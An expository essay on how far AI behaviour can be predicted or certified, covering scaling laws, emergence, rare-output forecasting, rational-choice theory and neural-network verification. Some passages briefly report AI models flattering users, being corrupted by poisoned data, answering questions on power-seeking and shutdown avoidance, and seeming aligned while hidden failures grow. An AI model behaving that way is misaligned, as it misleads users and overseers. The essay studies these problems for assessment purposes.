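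In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the models improve gradually and the scoring creates the jump, as in the five-digit sum example. They tested this on the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they added more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. A short test easily misses a weak ability. By the 3/*n* bound, a model that fails all 100 questions could still have a success rate of up to 3 per cent.

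They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. More than 92 per cent of those reports relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores. Finally, they made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks just by choosing a strict enough score.

Later work found jumps in performance that persist when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two sets of exam questions with continuous measures, including the probability of the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks where the choice of metric does not fully account for the jumps, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script. *Understanding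 AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported cases, since researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside networks during single training runs.

That verdict seems right. Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are correct, their result only partly reassures an authority. A car that gets four of the five steps of an emergency stop right still hits the obstacle, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. A developer could forecast that score from the smoother quantity, but only by knowing how the steps combine. The *p*⁵ calculation assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real models.

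### Predicting success task by task

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families, all trained by other people. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find a few underlying quantities that would account for most of the variation in the scores. One quantity, which resembles general ability, explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and three together explained about 97 per cent. Within each family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but families differed in how much ability they gained from the same compute.

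They then modelled the log-odds of failure on a harder task as a weighted sum of these abilities. A model fitted only to systems weaker than GPT-3.5 closely predicted GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks. The same approach predicted the benefit of letting models write out their reasoning or vote over several answers. However, the GPT-4 forecast used GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests, so it shows that engineers can predict one kind of performance from another in a finished model. This helps them plan tests, but it is not a forecast made before training.

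*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on saved versions of public models. The network predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional S-shaped curve. The improvement is substantial, but an assessor who relied on this method would have to trust a neural network's forecast of another network's performance.

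All of these methods predict an average score for a whole task. Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to predict a model's success on a single question. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. The language model GPT-4o uses these rubrics to rate each question from 0 to 5 on every demand (*Scales++*, 2025). A question about whether a drug is safe for someone with kidney failure might get a 4 for knowledge of natural science and a 0 for spatial reasoning.

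A model's results on many rated questions give a profile of its abilities on the scales used to rate the questions. A separate predictor, called an *assessor*, then uses a new question's ratings to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly, even if the question comes from an unfamiliar task. A system could use these estimates to decline questions that are too hard for it, but someone would still need to describe in advance what makes an input demanding. People can do this fairly well for exam questions but have no comparable rubric for camera images of a street.

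### How the chosen period changes a trend

Some forecasts extrapolate from trends over time, without using compute. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The table in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) shows the time horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019.

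The top model in that release, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. The same table yields two forecasts for the leading model a year later. If horizons double every 89 days, they would grow about seventeenfold, to about 92 hours. If they double every 196 days, the leading model would reach about 19 hours.

METR notes that the trend is also somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. According to the forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days when METR moved to its new set of tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval for the time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate.

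In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee notes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 would have implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The employee's forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative after a month. More data would not necessarily have helped, because forecasters have to judge whether a recent acceleration will last, and they cannot tell that from the fitted line.

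### Scaling laws for safety

Loss improves predictably as models grow, but the evidence is mixed on whether larger models are also safer. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models that plan actions for robots. Larger models produced workable plans far more often, but their rate of safe plans rose only 0.45 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 0.34 to 0.55).

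The paper explains this by treating safety as the product of how often a plan works and how often the model tries to avoid the danger. The second rate stayed between 38 and 57 per cent whatever the model's size. If it stays at 50 per cent while the share of workable plans doubles from 40 to 80 per cent, safe, workable plans double from 20 to 40 per cent. Workable plans that ignore the danger double too, but a chart of the safety rate alone would show only the improvement.

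*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) collects earlier findings on the effects of model size, which are mixed. In some studies larger models flattered users more and were easier to corrupt with poisoned training data, while in others size made no difference to how well models resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards. The paper also proves that if the burden of correcting a model is a sum of several power laws, fits to small models underestimate the exponent for large ones.

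A made-up example shows why. Let the number of failures needing correction be 100*N*^0.2 + *N*. Between *N* = 1 and *N* = 10, the slowly growing first term accounts for most failures, and a single power law through those two points predicts about 470 failures at *N* = 1,000. The true figure is about 1,400, because the second term grows faster and is now the larger of the two. A problem can thus be almost invisible in small models and still account for most failures in a large one. The paper adds that a model can appear fully aligned (behaving as its developers intend) while undetected failures increase.

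Scaling laws may be more dependable for the tools that monitor models. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect harmful content. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples, and measured how often a probe ranked a harmless example above a harmful one. Laws fitted to the smallest models in a family predicted this error rate for the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72 per cent of cases. Such predictions can help a team decide how many examples to label, but they do not identify which harmful messages the probe will miss.

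### Forecasting rare outputs

Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 1,000 requests for instructions to make a dangerous chemical, and it refuses them all. By the 3/*n* bound, as many as 3 in 1,000 similar requests might still succeed, which would mean 300 successes among 100,000 requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the AI company Anthropic, extracts more information from each refusal. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so a request it refuses once has some probability of working if someone repeats it, which the study calls the request's *elicitation probability*. If the harmful output is one particular sentence, researchers can calculate this probability from the probabilities the model gives to each word, without waiting for the sentence to appear.

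Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln *Q*(*n*) falls roughly as a power of *n*. Suppose that one test request in 100 exceeds a probability of 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ *Q*(*n*) falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when *n* grows tenfold. If this trend continues, it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase and reaches about 1.8 at *n* = 100,000. A developer who expects 100,000 requests should then expect one that elicits the behaviour about once in 60 tries, although the worst test request did so only about once in 10,000.

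The method fits this law to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. It has some theoretical support from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues tried it on four Claude models, with requests about 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. However, some forecasts were so far off that the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50.

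Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they falsely reassure developers. Of the forecasts, 34 per cent were underestimates, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the test requests. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave a model up to 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 0.05 on average, but they caution that a model may behave differently when it is not choosing from a list.

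The approach comes closer to what certification needs than ordinary scaling laws do, because it deals with the worst cases instead of the average. It still assumes that future requests come from the same source as the test requests, which may not hold because attackers adapt. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand, whereas deployed chatbots process billions of requests a day. The method also does not transfer directly to the braking network, which is deterministic. Engineers would need some other continuous measure of how close each run came to failure, such as the gap left between the car and the obstacle.

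### Averages and particular failures

Certifying a high-stakes system usually requires a limit on particular failures, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian. A scaling law predicts an average over a distribution of cases, and that average may barely change when one of these failures becomes much more common. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a child at dusk. The manufacturer trains a larger braking network, and its overall error rate falls from 2 to 1 per cent, as the scaling law predicted. But its error rate on images of children at dusk rises from 5 to 50 per cent. That rise adds less than 0.005 percentage points to the overall error rate, too little to show up on the fitted curve.

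The manufacturer can fit a separate curve for children at dusk if it has enough images of them. But it has to think of that category first, and even then the curve predicts the next network's error rate without guaranteeing it. A theory that explained why scaling laws hold, and when they stop holding, would give an assessor better reason to rely on them.

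## Predicting behaviour from axioms of rational choice and theories of learning

Two bodies of theory might give an assessor more to reason from than a fitted trend does. The theory of rational choice uses a system's goals and beliefs to predict what it will do, much as people predict one another's actions. Theories of deep learning are meant to predict what a network will become, given its design, its training data and the procedure that adjusts its weights.

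### The axioms of expected utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the standard theory of rational choice in the 1940s. It concerns an *agent*, meaning anything that chooses between actions, and its preferences between *lotteries*, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The agent's preferences must satisfy four axioms. *Completeness* means that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. *Transitivity* means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. *Continuity* means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it is indifferent between B and some gamble between A and C. *Independence* means that if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds, whatever C is.

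Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent obeying all four axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility. That is, a *utility function* gives each outcome a number, and the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average of these numbers. The agent need not calculate anything. Its preferences determine the numbers except for the zero point and the unit, which can be chosen freely, as on a temperature scale.

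Suppose a braking controller obeys the axioms, and a clear run has a utility of 1 and a collision a utility of 0. If the controller is indifferent between stopping and a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of a clear run and a 1 per cent chance of a collision, then stopping has a utility of 0.99. Driving on has an expected utility of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of an obstacle ahead. The controller therefore brakes whenever *p* exceeds 1 per cent, so we can predict its choice in every situation of this kind from a single measured preference.

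To apply the rule, an engineer also needs to know the controller's beliefs and options. Whether the car brakes for a particular image depends on the value of *p* that the controller assigns to that image, and finding this value may be as hard as predicting the braking pressure directly. Adding an option can also change what the car does. If the car can also swerve, with a utility of 0.995, it will swerve whenever *p* exceeds 0.5 per cent and never brake.

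Leonard Savage's later version of the theory derives beliefs as well as utilities from an agent's choices. However, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that an observer may be able to fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. A good fit therefore does not show that the agent has learned anything about its surroundings.

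### Two goals that fit the same record

An observer who has only past choices may also be unable to tell which goal produced them. For example, a self-driving delivery van might always take the quickest route through a flat city where each minute of driving uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours. Its choices fit a utility function equal to minus the journey time, but they also fit one equal to minus the energy used. The two are proportional in this city, so they rank all routes, and all gambles between routes, identically. Observing more journeys there would not show which one the van is maximising.

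The company then moves the van to a hilly city. One route goes over a hill, takes 10 minutes and uses 2 kilowatt-hours. Another goes round it, takes 15 minutes and uses 1.5. The van goes over the hill if it minimises time and round it if it minimises energy.

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, the field that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, has a corresponding result. According to Richens and colleagues, observers can fully determine an agent's goal only if they know its optimal behaviour in several environments. Observing the van in more cities helps, but each added city has to differ from the others in the right way, and the observers have to know which differences matter.

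### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

An observer who knows an agent's goal may not know its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out what such an observer can still predict. They describe the world with a *structural causal model*, a set of equations in which each variable depends on other variables and on hidden factors. An *intervention* replaces one of these equations with a fixed value, as when a drug holds a patient's blood pressure at a set level.

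They assume that an internal model of the same form describes the agent's decisions, and that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility under that model. They define the agent's "beliefs" as the probabilities that the model implies, and make no claim about how the system works inside. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment.

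In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients are of five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart, and their blood pressure is either 0 or 1.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Now suppose doctors want to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which holds blood pressure at 1. Types 1 and 4 have that value anyway, so their results carry over. Nobody has seen how types 2, 3 and 5 respond at that value, and the system's internal model could fill the gap in different ways. In one model that fits all the data, treatment 1 now works for 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. In another that fits equally well, treatment 1 works for 40 per cent and treatment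 0 for 80 per cent. The system's choice depends on which of these models it has learned, and nobody can work that out from its past decisions.

The observer can still put limits on the system's beliefs. Let Δ be the recovery rate the system expects from treatment 1 minus the rate it expects from treatment 0. Types 1 and 4 make up 40 per cent of patients. Treatment 1 works for both types and treatment 0 for only one, so together they contribute 0.2 to Δ. The other 60 per cent of patients could contribute anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The observations therefore narrow the range of Δ from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8, but the observer still cannot rule out either treatment.

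Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out an option only when the observed advantage of another outweighs everything the unobserved cases could contribute. In the treatment example, the observed advantage cannot be larger than the share of patients who already had the new blood pressure, so that share would have to be more than half. This requirement is hard to meet for the changes that worry an assessor, because they mostly involve conditions that were rare in training.

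The limits generally loosen as the assumptions become more realistic:

| Change in the patients | Assumption about the system | Range of Δ |
|---|---|---|
| A drug holds blood pressure at 1 | Its beliefs match the training data | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| A drug holds blood pressure at 1 | Its beliefs may differ from the data by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| A drug holds blood pressure at 1 | It pursues its own measure of recovery, which registers at least 90% of recorded recoveries | −0.64 to 0.82 |
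| 90% have a blood pressure of 1, for unknown reasons | Its beliefs match the training data and the new blood-pressure figures | −0.55 to 1 |
| Blood pressure changes in some unspecified way | Its beliefs match the training data | −1 to 1 |

Past behaviour gives no information in the last row, or when the system's own measure of recovery has no known relation to the recorded one. If the system maximises utility only roughly, the observer can rule out an option only when another is better by a clear margin. The limits tighten when the observer has seen the system in several environments, or knows something about the causal structure, such as which hidden factors could influence both blood pressure and recovery.

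### World models inside capable agents

These limits apply to an observer who infers everything from the agent's past decisions. An engineer who could extract the agent's internal model would know more, and Richens and colleagues give some reason to think that capable agents have one. They prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a *world model*, a mathematical description of how its actions change its surroundings.

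The agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe and reach. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability *P*. The agent accepts goals made of up to *n* steps, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then estimate every *P* by setting the agent either-or goals. For instance, the observer could tell a robot to press a stiff button 100 times and let it choose in advance between two targets, at most 30 successful presses or more than 30. A competent robot picks the more likely target, so the observer can estimate how often a press succeeds by varying the threshold.

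The error in each estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.5, *n* = 201 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.05. For an agent with half the best possible success rate, the limit is 0.07, so even an unreliable agent must have a fairly accurate model if it can pursue long goals. But for a rare event with *P* = 0.001, even a perfect agent's error could be as large as 0.003, three times the probability itself, so the theorem does not ensure that a capable agent has learned about rare failures.

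Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see everything or that act partly at random. Richens and Everitt had already proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment, because one usually cannot tell from the probabilities *P* which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

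These theorems help an assessor less than they may seem to. To predict an agent's behaviour in a new situation, an observer needs both its world model and its goal, and the 2025 theorem supplies only the model. That theorem also assumes that the agent competently pursues whatever goals it receives, and the 2024 theorem assumes that it adapts well to change, both of which an assessor would want to establish. The 2025 theorem shows that an agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no world model, and the theorem does not apply to the braking network, which has only one task.

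### Testing language models against the axioms

Researchers can test directly whether a language model's choices obey the axioms. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, using pairs drawn from a set of 500 such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions, because models do not always give the same answer.

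They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the model picks *x* over *y* with probability

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models were more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness. Their preferences were also more transitive. Among the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples.

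Later studies found that this coherence has limits. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a book, receiving $10 should make them indifferent to swapping the lamp for the book. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that a single ranking plus random noise could not explain the violations of transitivity, even with the wording and the order of the options held fixed.

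Utilities that predict a model's choices well may predict little else about its behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models that predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held out from the fit. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations as if for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who could not see the prize preferred the work written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

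The models could have done better work, since the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt stressed the importance of performing well. The models also took some account of the prizes, because the quality of their work fell when the prize was plainly harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices in a questionnaire are not evidence of goals that drive behaviour elsewhere.

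These results may be compatible, because a single ranking can predict most of a model's choices even if the rest follow a pattern that no single ranking could produce. Such a ranking is good enough to forecast answers to similar questions. But to derive the model's behaviour in a new setting, an engineer would need the axioms to hold there too, or a version of the theorem that allows for a known rate of violations.

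### Networks that theorists can solve

Theories of learning start from better-known facts. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that a network's design, its data and the rule that updates its weights are all explicit, and that researchers can record every weight at every step of training. But these networks are complex, so theorists begin with simplified ones whose training they can solve exactly.

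A *deep linear network* multiplies its input by one set of weights after another, without the nonlinear steps that ordinary networks apply in between. In the smallest case, the network multiplies two equal weights to get a strength *a*, and training raises *a* from a tiny starting value *a*₀ towards the true strength *s* of a pattern in the data. With continuous training, *a* grows at a rate of 2*a*(*s* − *a*) and reaches half of *s* at time ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1)/(2*s*). If *a*₀ is 0.001, this takes until time 1.3 for a pattern of strength 3 and time 3.5 for a pattern of strength 1. The network shows little sign of learning each pattern for a while and then picks it up quickly.

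Under suitable starting conditions, larger deep linear networks also learn the strongest patterns first, and ordinary networks often learn simple patterns before complex ones. Learning in this order is one way an ability could appear suddenly during training. But a deep linear network only computes weighted sums of its inputs, so it could not recognise a pedestrian.

Theorists can also solve networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer. If the starting weights have a conventional scale, each weight barely changes during training. The network's prediction for a new input is then a weighted combination of the training answers, based on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs called the *neural tangent kernel*. Theorists can use this to calculate the average error on new data accurately. However, the network's internal representations stay almost unchanged, so it does not learn new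 features of its data as real networks do. As a result, the theory often overestimates how much data real networks need.

With a different starting scale, infinitely wide networks do learn features. These networks are harder to solve, but studying them has shown developers how to adjust training settings as networks get larger, so that a step size tuned on a small model is also close to the best one for a large model.

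*Singular learning theory*, which builds on work by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, predicts abrupt changes in what a network learns. It describes an ideal Bayesian learner that assigns a probability to every possible setting of the network's weights. After *n* examples, the learner favours the kind of solution with the lowest value of roughly *nL* + λ ln *n*, where *L* is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose one solution is simple and another has a loss lower by 0.01 but a λ higher by 5. The learner favours the simple solution until 0.01*n* exceeds 5 ln *n*, at about 4,200 examples, and then switches to the more accurate one. Real training follows a single path through the possible weights, so it may switch at a different point or not at all.

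These theories are still far from predicting the behaviour of a deployed model. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws in realistic settings. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) says that no systematic theory predicts which forms of reasoning will emerge at a given scale. Researchers have reverse-engineered a small network trained on modular arithmetic, but the leading models are many orders of magnitude larger.

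### Whether a general theory is possible

Simon and colleagues nonetheless expect a theory that resembles physics, where researchers found regularities such as Kepler's and Boyle's laws long before they could explain them. They point to similar regularities in training, including one in the sharpness of the loss, which is how strongly the loss curves as the weights change. When developers train a network on all its data at once with a fixed step size η, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Theory partly explains this value, because on a simple bowl-shaped loss any greater curvature would make each step overshoot by more than the last. Simon and colleagues also argue that theories of parts of language models are already useful, in reply to the objection that these models are too complex for such a theory.

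They hope that the theory will provide rigorous foundations for AI safety, but they expect it to describe coarse aggregate quantities and to favour accurate predictions of the average case over strict bounds on the worst case. Even if they are right, an assessor might have a well-founded scaling law but no upper bound on how often a self-driving car fails to brake for a child at dusk.

Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that no usable theory of a large network is possible. He imagines a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Passing 120 tests gives almost no evidence about its other answers, because no simple rule connects them. In his view, a large network is similar, because a theory of it would be a list of billions of weights, and the only way to get a prediction from that list would be to run the network.

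Other works reach similar conclusions with different arguments. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) compares networks to cellular automata, grids of cells that follow simple rules but whose later states can often be found only by simulating every step. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) argues that a learned system has probably already found the most efficient way to do its computation, so an observer would have no more efficient way to simulate it. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that existing language models can carry out any computation given a suitable prompt, and no general procedure can predict the result of every computation.

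These arguments make it unlikely that anyone will find a shortcut for predicting every output of a large network, but they do not rule out predicting its general properties. A litre of gas contains far more molecules than any network has weights, yet its pressure follows a simple law. Ordinary computers can also carry out any computation, and engineers can still predict how a flight-control program will behave. Worden goes too far when he says that no one can deduce any general property of a network across a set of inputs. For some small networks, engineers can already prove that no input within a stated range will produce a forbidden output.

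## Proving properties of a trained neural network

To prove a property of a network, engineers define a set *X* of inputs they want to cover and a set *Y* of outputs they accept, then show that the network's output lies in *Y* for every input in *X*. For the braking network, *X* might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a pedestrian by at most one shade per pixel, and *Y* every braking pressure above 80 per cent of the maximum. If the image is greyscale and measures 100 by 100 pixels, *X* has about 10 to the power of 4,771 members, too many to test individually. A proof covers them all, but it doesn't apply to any other image. It also covers only the network, so to prove that the car stops, engineers would need a mathematical model of the brakes and the road as well.

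*X* and *Y* together form a *specification*, a precise statement of which behaviour is acceptable. A *verifier* is a program that checks a network against its specification.

### Two neurons, worked by hand

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU neurons:

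*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

Suppose the specification is *y* ≤ 1.5. The simplest way to check it is *interval arithmetic*, which computes the range of possible values one step at a time. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for *h*₂, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, although they can never both be positive.

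Interval arithmetic is the crudest form of *bound propagation*. A better form, *linear relaxation*, encloses each ReLU between straight lines and keeps the inputs in the formulas. When *z* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the line (*z* + 1)/2. Therefore

*h*₁ ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 and *h*₂ ≤ (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2.

When we add these, the inputs cancel and leave *y* ≤ 1, which proves the specification.

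The straight lines only approximate the ReLU. At *z* = 0, the upper line is at 0.5, while the ReLU gives 0. This error matters for a more demanding specification, *y* ≤ *x*₁ + *x*₂. When both inputs are 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows any value up to 1, so it cannot rule out a violation.

*Branch and bound* removes the error by splitting the problem into cases. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the second neuron gives 0 and *y* is exactly *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1 and at most *x*₁ + *x*₂. If *x*₁ < *x*₂, the same argument works with the inputs swapped, so both specifications hold everywhere.

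A network with *n* neurons could have 2ⁿ cases, which is too many to check individually when *n* is in the hundreds. The verifier therefore splits the problem by the sign of one neuron at a time and calculates bounds for each half. It discards any half whose bounds prove the specification and splits the others again. Fixing the sign of one neuron often determines the signs of many more.

A verifier is *sound* if it never claims to have proved something false. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a *counterexample*, an input that violates the specification. For the specification *y* ≤ 0.9, the input *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0 is a counterexample. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, because it sometimes returns "unknown". Branch and bound can be both sound and complete, but it may take impractically long.

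### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It uses the distance to an intruding aircraft, the angles between the two and their speeds to choose among five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a possible problem for certified aircraft hardware with limited memory. They later tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Testers had run earlier versions through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot cover every combination of distance, angle and speed.

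Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) described Reluplex, a verifier that could handle these networks. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, whereas earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities. It searches for a counterexample by giving every neuron a value, temporarily allowing some values to break the ReLU rule. It then repairs the values that break it one by one, and splits a neuron into two cases only after repairing it five times. After splits on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds on neuron values often determined which case applied to each of the rest.

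Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in an average of about 11 minutes each. A property about a distant and much slower intruder took an average of 2.7 hours to check on 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. A third property took 50 hours to check on a single network.

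Some properties did not hold. For example, Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-rated advisory when the intruder was distant and slow, but Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. The networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory, even if it was a turn. On reflection this behaviour was acceptable, so the error was in the specification.

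### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, three of which settled all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu network and property within the limit of 116 seconds per combination. One of the three, PyRAT, proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds.

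The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry, which used linear relaxation without branch and bound, settled fewer than half. The table shows the winner's results on some of the test sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
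|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, which classifies photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for small images in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The organisers of several test sets removed the easy problems, so these success rates do not describe typical ones. But the table shows that a network's size is a poor guide to how difficult its problems are. The tool settled every problem on VGG16, where the permitted changes ranged from a single pixel to the whole image. It failed on more than a third of the problems on the transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, contain operations that straight lines approximate less well than they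 approximate a ReLU. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and the permitted changes were at most 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel.

Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That claim is hard to check because the test's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples. A tool that answered "proved" every time, even wrongly, would have achieved the same result. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other test sets.

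Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained with one of the best current methods. On a standard set of small colour images in ten categories, one classifier was right 83.5 per cent of the time. For 66.0 per cent of the images, the verifier could prove that the classifier's answer was correct and would stay correct under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design was right 57.2 per cent of the time, and the verifier could prove this for 35.5 per cent of the images. Across six such networks, 5 per cent of the checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

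The results also depend on expert tuning. Participants in the 2025 competition chose their tools' settings, but had to do so before seeing the final test problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers of the 2026 competition say they want future editions to involve less tuning.

### Checking the verifier

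Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. One tool in the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT, gave 94 wrong answers, and even the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none and settled 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

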